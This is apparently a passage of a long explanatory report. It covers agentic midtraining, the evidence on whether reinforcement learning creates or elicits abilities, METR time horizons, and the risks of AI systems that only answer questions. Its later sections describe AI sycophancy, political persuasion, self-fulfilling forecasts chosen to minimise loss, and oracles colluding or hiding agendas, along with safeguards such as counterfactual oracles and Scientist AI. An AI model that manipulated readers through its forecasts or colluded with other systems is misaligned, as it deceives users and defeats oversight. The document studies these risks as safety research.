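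The scaffold also made a large difference in this experiment. The version without midtraining solved 59.7% of the tasks with OpenHands but only 42.1% with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Midtraining on trajectories from more than ten scaffolds raised the Codex score to 61.1%. Evidently, much of what the model learned was how to work with an unfamiliar scaffold.

Singhal and colleagues left the tools' results out of the loss, so the model learned to write only the agent's part of a trajectory. When they included the results, the model later scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% when they left them out. Both figures are low because this comparison used an earlier fine-tuning recipe. The difference resembles the conflict between predicting and acting that Li and colleagues described. Leaving the results out may also help stop models from making up their tools' results, because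 training no longer rewards the network for writing them.

Much smaller models also benefit from agentic midtraining. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on about 200 billion tokens of trajectories covering mathematics, programming, research and tool use. After the same post-training, the model solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified with agentic midtraining and 12.4% without it. Its score on one test of calling tools was slightly lower with midtraining, at 58.0% compared with 59.3%. The report's subtitle refers to "unlocking" the model's native agentic potential, although the developers used extensive training to teach this ability.

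*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex, similarly reports that written reasoning in the training data was not enough to produce a strong agent, and that adding interactions with tools before post-training improved the results of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

That model also shows how much a "base model" of late 2026 can differ from a network trained only on web text. Yandex calls it a base model, although its last stage of training concentrated on reasoning and agent data. That stage raised its score on AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition, from 33% to 97%, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct.

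### Whether taught agency is latent

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual division between training stages, in which pretraining builds broad knowledge and fine-tuning shapes how a model uses and acts on it. Agentic midtraining doesn't fit this division well, because it teaches a model how to act through token prediction, the same method that taught it facts.

If latent agency just means an ability that a model has but doesn't show when it answers questions, then agency learned in midtraining counts. This is the sense that matters to anyone who releases a base model, because a person who downloads Qwen3.5 35B can get a working but unreliable agent from it with the right format and no further training, wherever the model learned to do this.

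But the argument for the questioner's first claim was about what a model learns from people's writing, and a midtrained model has learned partly from the trajectories of other AI agents. Many of those agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the skill in their trajectories may have come from reward. A model that learns this skill from the trajectories has it before its own post-training, but that doesn't show that human text was enough to produce it.

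The best evidence about the effects of ordinary text therefore comes from the model that solved 10% of its tasks before it was trained on any trajectories, and from PaLM, which did well at simple chores in a text game after a few examples. PaLM's results date from 2022, when there was hardly any text about AI agents to train on. Both results suggest that pretraining on ordinary text produces some real agency, but not much of what a current coding agent can do.

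## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

The questioner's third claim was that reinforcement learning (RL) releases an agentic ability that a model already has rather than creating it. Post-trained models complete more software tasks than their base versions, but developers put them through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the difference what RL contributed. A better test is to compare a model before and after training it with RL alone. Researchers first did this in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the answers.

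### Learning from checkable rewards

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the reward came from a second network that predicted which answers people would prefer. For reasoning models and agents, developers now rely heavily on rewards that an ordinary program calculates by comparing an answer with the known one or running tests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the first kind of training as teaching taste and the second as teaching judgment.

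Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The training program samples eight attempts from the network, each with its written reasoning. Two end with 408, which is correct, and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0. A common method called GRPO then compares each reward *R* with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less probable. It then samples new attempts from the changed network and repeats the process over thousands of problems.

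The reward applies to the whole attempt. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it by starting again and reaches the right answer, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every *A* is zero and the network learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99% of the time. This is the main theoretical reason for thinking that RL can only strengthen what a model already does.

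Many versions of RL also penalise the network for moving away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the ideal result of such training as

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *p*₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to an attempt *y*, *β* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *β* = 0.2, a correct attempt gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over a wrong one. If the starting model was right 2% of the time, the trained model is right 75% of the time. If it was right once in a million attempts, the trained model is right about once in 7,000, which is still useless.

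### Eliciting an ability and creating one

Li and Liu say that training *elicits* an ability if it raises the probability of something the model could already produce within a practical budget of attempts and computation. Training *creates* an ability if it lets the model produce something within that budget that it couldn't before. The definitions need a budget because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. Without a limit on attempts, even a network with random parameters would count as already able to do almost anything.

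They also argue that the training method doesn't settle whether training created an ability or elicited an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, while RL that keeps the model close to its starting point may only elicit one.

Researchers usually try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*, this is

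pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time (its pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). If RL only makes rare successes common, the trained model should do much better than the starting model with one attempt, but the starting model should catch up when both get many attempts. If RL creates an ability, the trained model should stay ahead even with many attempts.

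Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models that other groups had trained with checkable rewards. In mathematics, the starting models were base models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. In programming, the starting models had already been through some post-training. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

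In mathematics, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes to check whether they were lucky guesses. In a set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt was properly reasoned. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

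Training a model on correct answers can make some problems harder for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training maximises the average reward, so the network can improve on some problems while losing the ability to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and RL raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but the average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their own training runs, where the model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

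These results are good evidence that, in mathematics and programming, the RL of early 2025 mostly elicited abilities that models already had. They are less informative about agents. Pass@128 gives full credit for one success and 127 failures, which is fair if somebody can check the answers and discard the failures. An agent changing a company's records can't make 127 failed attempts first. Yue and colleagues also suggested that longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might get past the limit they had found.

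### Whether a combination of old skills is a new one

Studies responding to Yue and colleagues reach different conclusions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists one in which prolonged RL let models solve new problems, one that attributed the gains to new combinations of existing skills, and one that attributed them to behaviour already latent in the base model.

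Wang and colleagues show that much of this disagreement is about terminology. They invented systems of algebra that no model could have read about, and used RL to train models on single operations. They then tested the models on problems that chained two to five operations. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

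In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If RL raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. They call this a new capability because they count an ability as absent when a model fails all of 128 attempts. But a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts, so with that larger budget the same training would count as eliciting an ability the model already had.

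### Two experiments on search agents

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. Their model answered questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches, one after the other. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", for example, the model must find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. Unless the model already knows the director, more attempts can't make up for having only one search in each.

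Zhai and colleagues trained a model with RL on 200 questions. They then gave it and the starting model 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The trained model solved 81 questions, including five that the starting model never solved. The starting model solved 77, including one that the trained model never solved. With a single attempt, the trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, and they conclude that RL had expanded what the agent could do.

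A split of five questions to one is a very small difference. If the training had no effect and each of the six questions was equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The control condition also shows how easily two models can differ on individual questions. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, each model solved three that the other missed. A model that fails 64 times in a row could also still have a success rate of nearly 5%.

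Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to the second search depending on the first. But the split was also five to one on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. On the dependent questions, both models stopped improving after about two searches, so RL hadn't taught the agent to search for longer.

The evidence that RL did better than supervised fine-tuning is somewhat stronger. A third model, fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The RL-trained model solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning also made the model's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting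 model and 45 for the RL-trained model.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, which could already work as a search agent, to write reports from a collection of biomedical abstracts. After three rounds of RL, the better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen by the starting model. The trained model also scored higher than the starting model when both had the same number of attempts, whatever that number was, as we would expect if RL had created a new ability.

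They also trained the model on hard questions about web documents. The trained model solved, at least some of the time, 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed sixteen times, although the researchers had removed all of these from the training data. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model couldn't solve these questions. If it had a 3% chance on each one, running it sixteen more times would solve about 39% of them at least once. The comparison across different numbers of attempts avoids this problem because it doesn't select questions that the starting model failed by chance.

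Another of their results is directly relevant to the questioner's idea about memory. When the record of a search grew too long, the agent replaced it with its own summary, and RL trained it both to search and to write these summaries. To find out which skill had improved, the researchers had one model search while another wrote the summaries.

| Model that searched | Model that wrote the summaries | Score on web questions |
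|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 0.44 |
| RL-trained | Starting model | 0.46 |
| Starting model | RL-trained | 0.54 |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from better summaries. This supports the questioner's view that poor memory was holding the agent back, but the scaffold already provided a memory, and the remedy was to train the model to use it well.

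Neither experiment began with a base model. Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Both studies therefore measure what RL adds to earlier post-training, and we can't infer from them how much agency the models had after pretraining.

### Better recovery without better steps

Zhu and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of task. In one, the model has to cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into a hole. In another, it writes a program, sees which tests fail and revises the program, for up to ten turns. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting models at up to 128 attempts, unlike the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested.

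The obvious explanation is that the trained model chooses better actions. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took situations from the middle of both models' attempts and sampled 16 next actions from each model in every situation. They calculated exactly how good each move on the lake was, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed.

The trained 4-billion-parameter model chose better actions on average in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the lake situations. Its actions were slightly worse overall. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose steadily while the quality of single steps fell.

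The result reversed after a mistake. Zhu and colleagues introduced errors by making a random move away from the goal or by having a smaller model damage the program. After these errors, the trained model chose better 67.3% of the time in programming and 65.7% on the lake, and it was also more likely to finish the task.

| | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the lake after an introduced error | 38.6% | 51.3% |
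| Finished the program after an introduced error | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| Corrected a failed tool call in the next action | 27.2% | 41.4% |
| Solved a programming task within a quarter of the usual turns | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| Solved a programming task within all ten turns | 48.3% | 59.0% |

The last two rows give the chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With few turns, the trained model did worse than the starting model. It did better only when it had enough turns to use what it had learned about recovering.

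This makes sense because a model that submits a poor program on its first turn and fixes it on its fourth gets the same reward as one that gets it right immediately, so nothing in the training discourages the poor first try. Zhu and colleagues changed this by varying the number of turns allowed during training. The quality of single steps then held steady or rose slightly, and the success rate within a quarter of the usual turns was on average 7.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary RL. The weak single steps therefore result from one way of doing RL and are not inevitable. Developers may want to avoid them in agents that can delete files or move money, because a later turn can't always undo a mistake.

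The evidence has some limits. The models were small, and Zhu and colleagues could score single steps on only two tasks. An error that a researcher introduces may also be easier to spot than one that follows from the model's own misunderstanding. The third row of the table eases this concern, because those 191 failed tool calls were the models' own mistakes, about half from each model.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

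Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 4% of its steps and fixes half of them, while any mistake it doesn't fix ruins the task. Each step then has a 98% chance of doing no lasting harm, and the chance of completing a 50-step task is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

Now suppose RL teaches the agent to fix three quarters of its mistakes, but it still makes as many as before. This halves the unrecovered errors to 1% of steps, and the chance of success rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

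| Steps in the task | Success with 2% unrecovered errors per step | Success with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13% |

On a ten-step task, people might hardly notice the difference. On a 200-step task, the same change makes success about seven times as likely.

The calculation treats each step as independent, but Rahman and colleagues found in agents' logs that a wrong step makes another one more likely. That probably makes recovery even more valuable, since fixing one mistake early prevents others.

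### Likely steps and unlikely trajectories

Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's behaviour was under the starting model, using command-line tasks of up to 50 turns. The trained model's individual actions were almost as probable under the starting model as its own. But for whole successful trajectories, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities averaged about 228, which makes a trajectory roughly 10⁹⁹ times as probable under the trained model.

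Small differences in token probability can multiply to a ratio this large. For a hypothetical trajectory of 20,000 tokens, the trained model would only have to make each token about 1% more probable than the starting model does. The ratio also exaggerates the difference in ability, because it applies to the trajectory's exact wording, and the starting model might complete the same task in other words.

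In experiments that tested base models as agents, the base version of Qwen3.5 35B revised its code after 32% of failed tests, and the post-trained version did so after 64%. If a task's tests failed ten times and the model had to revise its code each time to succeed, the base model would get through all ten about once in 89,000 attempts and the post-trained model about once in 87. With 128 attempts, the base model would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once and the post-trained model a 77% chance.

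By the pass@128 test, training has created an ability here, although it only doubled the frequency of something the base model already did a third of the time. Zhai and colleagues accept both descriptions of their own agent, concluding that RL expanded its abilities by reweighting strategies it already had.

On long tasks, the base model can already take the individual steps, so the questioner's third claim is roughly right about those. But the full sequence is so unlikely that nobody could sample the base model often enough to see it. RL has to make the right steps reliable enough to occur together, which it can do without teaching the model any new steps. "Latent" and "unlock" are poor words for this because they suggest that the base model already has the whole ability.

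It also means that a base model's failure on a test is weak evidence about what the model could do after reinforcement learning. Someone who sees a hundred sampled attempts at a long task fail might conclude that the model is far from being able to do it, when correcting itself somewhat more often would be enough.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

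The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

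Simple arithmetic partly explains this growth. If a model has a constant chance of ruining a task for each hour the task would take a human, halving that chance doubles the model's time horizon. For the horizon to grow from one hour to 27, the rate of fatal errors would have to fall from about one every hour and a half to about one every 39 hours. Real tasks aren't so uniform, so these rates are only a rough guide.

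The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also changed its set of tasks between the early and late figures.

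Some evidence supports giving RL much of the credit. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers have used RL most. It didn't find the same acceleration on a test without tools, which recent RL had not focused on, but the earlier data for that test were too sparse to be sure. METR's update also supports this view. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

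But the pattern has other possible causes. Developers also added more code, mathematics and agent trajectories to pretraining and midtraining, which would favour the same subjects. Scaffolds improved too, and models now spend more computation on each task.

A forecast based on RL has also not come true so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Tenfold growth in a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so by November 2026 the pace had not dropped. Either RL still had room to grow, or other things were contributing more than the post assumed.

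METR's figures don't show which of these explanations is right, because they describe finished models. Measuring RL's contribution would require training copies of one pretrained network with and without RL, then testing them all on the same long tasks. For the models at the top of METR's chart, only the companies that built them could do this, because they don't release their base models.

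## Risks of a system that only answers questions

A company could take one of the models at the top of METR's chart, disconnect its tools and let it only answer questions. The model could then no longer delete a folder or send an email by itself, but it could still cause harm because people act on its answers. Some of the ways this can happen don't require the model to have any goals.

### Answers that influence the reader

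A system may give an answer because it is true or because of the effect it will have on the reader, and ordinary post-training partly rewards answers for their effect. InstructGPT, for example, learned to give answers that people preferred, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit launched by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, attributes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to this kind of training. A model can be sycophantic without planning to influence its user, because training has made flattering answers more likely.

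In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well 19 language models could change people's minds through conversation alone, in experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the person and using a larger model mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

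In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested how conversations with a language model affect voters. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a conversation with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

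The participants in these studies had agreed to hear the model out, so the effects are probably smaller when people can end the conversation. The researchers also told the models which side to argue for, so the results show that models can persuade people but give little evidence of whether they would try to unprompted. A political campaign or a fraudster could still misuse this ability, because they can tell a model what to argue for.

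Courts are now hearing claims about ordinary conversations too. "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states. If the allegations are true, the model caused harm through what it said, whether or not it wanted to.

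A system with a goal of its own could push thousands of users in the same direction. It wouldn't have to lie, because choosing which true facts to mention is often enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an oracle can count as an agent, since its answers affect the world through its users' decisions.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

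Suppose a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Forecasts of traffic and stock prices also influence their outcomes.

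If the influence is strong, several different forecasts can all be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with many customers withdrawing their money at once. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the newspaper prints a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

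*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) equals *p*, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table also gives the average loss for each forecast, using the same −log *p* formula as in pretraining.

| Forecast printed | True chance of a run once people have read it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
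| 70% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.25 |

The forecast of 60% is correct but unstable. If the newspaper prints a slightly lower number, the true chance falls below that number, and correcting the forecast lowers the chance again. If it prints a slightly higher number, the same process pushes the forecast up. Only the 10% and 90% forecasts are stable.

These two forecasts are equally accurate, since each is exactly right once the newspaper has printed it. They also have the same loss, but the bank probably survives if the first is printed and probably fails if the second is. A different scoring formula might give one of them a better score, but not because it was better for the bank's customers.

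Something else has to determine the forecast, and it could be an accident of training. Suppose the developer keeps retraining the forecaster to match what happened after its last forecast. After eleven rounds, a forecast that started at 50% will be at 11%, and one that started at 70% will be at 89%. Nobody chose either result, and the forecaster has no preference about the bank. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to a stable prediction if the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough and the loss function meets certain conditions.

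A system that chose its forecast to minimize its loss, taking into account the forecast's effect on readers, would do worse than either. It would print about 97%. This overstates the danger, but it makes a run so likely that a confident forecast gets a low loss. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that standard scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

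A system with an aim other than accuracy, such as making the bank fail, could forecast a 90% chance of failure without becoming less accurate, and anyone checking its track record would find nothing wrong.

A machine that only minimises its prediction errors could still manipulate people, because a forecast that makes itself true has a low error. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the researcher Abram Demski, the inventor of such a machine wrongly believes that it can't manipulate anyone. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that the machine may not need to know much about itself to make such forecasts.

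This loop appears when people read a model's forecasts and the developer then trains the model on what happened, or chooses among versions of the model by how accurate their forecasts were. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text doesn't create the loop.

### Plans people can't check, and help for people with bad aims

People may also carry out a plan that they don't understand. An engineer might ask a model what code to put into a robot and paste in the reply without reading it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another said that a chess program that only rates moves becomes a player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves.

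A better test, suggested by a third participant, seems to be whether a system selects its outputs to bring about a result. An agent does, which is worrying because it will change its outputs if people try to prevent that result. A true oracle answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people will do with the answer, so taking its advice doesn't turn it into something that works against them.

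This test is less reassuring for plans than for forecasts, because truth doesn't determine which plan to give. Suppose a builder asks for the plan most likely to finish a bridge by June. An honest answer might leave out a safety inspection, since inspections cause delays. The goal would come from the builder's question, which didn't mention safety, and not from the system. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking their proposed system for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. Choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward, and when the goal conflicts with the safety rules, this favours plans that exploit loopholes in the rules.

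A system also doesn't need a goal to help someone who wants to hurt people, and accuracy increases this risk, since a correct recipe for a poison is much more dangerous than a wrong one. A user can also do by hand what a scaffold does, carrying out each answer and reporting the result. Better forecasts and more honest answers would make such a user more effective.

### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, later designed an oracle that gains nothing by influencing its readers. He and Xavier O'Rorke described it in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

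1. Someone asks a question whose answer will become known later, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month.
2. The oracle writes its forecast, and the computer keeps it hidden.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the forecast before anyone reads it, with a chance of, say, 1%.
4. If it erases the forecast, an automatic program keeps a sealed copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
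5. Otherwise people read the forecast, and the oracle gets the same fixed reward whatever it wrote.

The oracle's forecast can affect its reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle does best by answering as if nobody will. It gains nothing by forecasting 97% to cause a bank run, because no newspaper reports the forecast in the cases where it can affect the reward.

Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle will answer 30%, however readers would react. But by the formula above, publishing 30% lowers the true chance to 24.6%, so the published forecast is wrong. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, and we are no longer in that world once we have read it.

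The method also needs questions whose answers a program can score within a reasonable time. A program can score a forecast about next month, but scoring the design of a new drug would be much harder if nobody is allowed to read the design. Using several oracles could also undermine the method. If people read one oracle's answer, that answer could steer events to match another oracle's erased forecast, and both oracles might score well over time. One critic in the LessWrong discussion thinks such collusion basically defeats the proposal.

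In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a simpler version in which the user asks for the probability of an event on the assumption that the computer deletes the answer. This requires no random erasure, but the system has to reason as if the assumption were true. If the assumption contradicts what the system learned in training, any probability may seem acceptable, and the system is again free to choose its answer.

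Other proposals allow for the effects of forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends making forecasts conditional on how people respond. The newspaper could ask how likely the bank is to fail if a tenth of its customers withdraw their money. Printing the answer wouldn't make it false as long as the forecast affects the bank only through those withdrawals.

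Heitzig wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that people fix in advance. For simple questions, the set is usually a range from the probability without any forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated questioning would reach. For the bank, this would be roughly 10% to 30%. A version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast would give a range of 10% to 90%, which takes away the oracle's choice, but the newspaper wouldn't learn much from it.

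### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most developed recent plan for a powerful AI that only predicts. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to give probabilities for answers, without being trained to achieve results in the world. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act), and hopes to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

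The 2025 paper acknowledges that agency could still emerge. A system with any goal in the real world could pursue that goal through its users. If it valued long-term accuracy, it might try to make the world more predictable. And if several different forecasts would each come true if made, even a system that only tried to be right would in effect have a choice between them.

Bengio and colleagues list several safeguards. Training uses a fixed dataset, so changing the world can't improve the system's score. They design the training objective so that each question has a single correct answer, provided the question doesn't contradict itself. The system also starts each question with no memory of earlier ones. This last safeguard depends on the users, since someone who pastes in earlier answers gives the system a memory, and perhaps a goal, as in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

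The preference for simple theories is another safeguard. A theory that includes a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and every extra bit of description halves its initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. This gives good reason to expect few such theories among those to which the system assigns substantial probability. The argument is weaker for the neural network that approximates these theories, because its parameters may not follow the same preference. A theory that explains human behaviour also has to describe people who plan and deceive, so it would already contain part of what a hidden agenda requires.

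*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal argument. It starts by relabelling the training data, so that a measured temperature is marked as a fact but most text is marked only as something a particular person said. The network then has to estimate whether the claim was true, as one possible explanation for why the person made it. The network should therefore learn to explain writers instead of imitating them the way a base model does. Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it would return a probability such as 0.05.

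They also require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may favour a version of the network because of what its answers would cause. Even choosing between two saved versions by their accuracy after release would break the rule. The network can still predict the effects of its answers when asked, and the program around it uses these predictions as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The network estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the program withholds the 55% estimate.

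The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by their training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

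Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the same danger. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards those errors for their effects. Both arguments are plausible, but neither number has been measured in a trained system, and the case for safety depends mostly on *C*. Networks often learn things that training didn't directly reward, as the keys in the maze experiment suggest. The method for relabelling the data also exists only as a set of requirements so far, without a finished algorithm.

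The argument mainly addresses manipulation and self-serving forecasts. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of any agent that people build on the predictor, although the guardrail should help with bad plans and malicious users.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) gives the predictor a supervising role. For example, if an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other checks and controls operate alongside it. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

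### Whether anyone can build a safe oracle

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI, Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps was a misleading example. Its users know what a good route looks like, and a bad one rarely does much harm. A far more capable system could propose a plan that no user understood, and it would have to select which of the plan's many consequences to report. To select well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, and building one is also the main difficulty in giving an agent safe goals.

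Karnofsky's tool was supposed to avoid this by showing its calculations and the options it had rejected. Scientist AI similarly has a component that writes out the statements behind a prediction so that the network can give each a probability. Training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. This should make it harder to hide a bad plan behind a convincing explanation, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold knowledge that it can't express in words.

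When Steve defended research on oracles, a commenter replied that making sure an oracle isn't secretly an agent seems as hard as any other problem in AI safety. Steve had assumed in his post that somebody would solve this problem, and asked whether a safe oracle would then be worth having.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of Scientist AI doubt that a sharp line separates agents from other systems. They point out that several models of the world might fit the data equally well yet give different answers, and that a much more intelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. They also think a network trained to predict deceptive people might apply what it has learned to itself.

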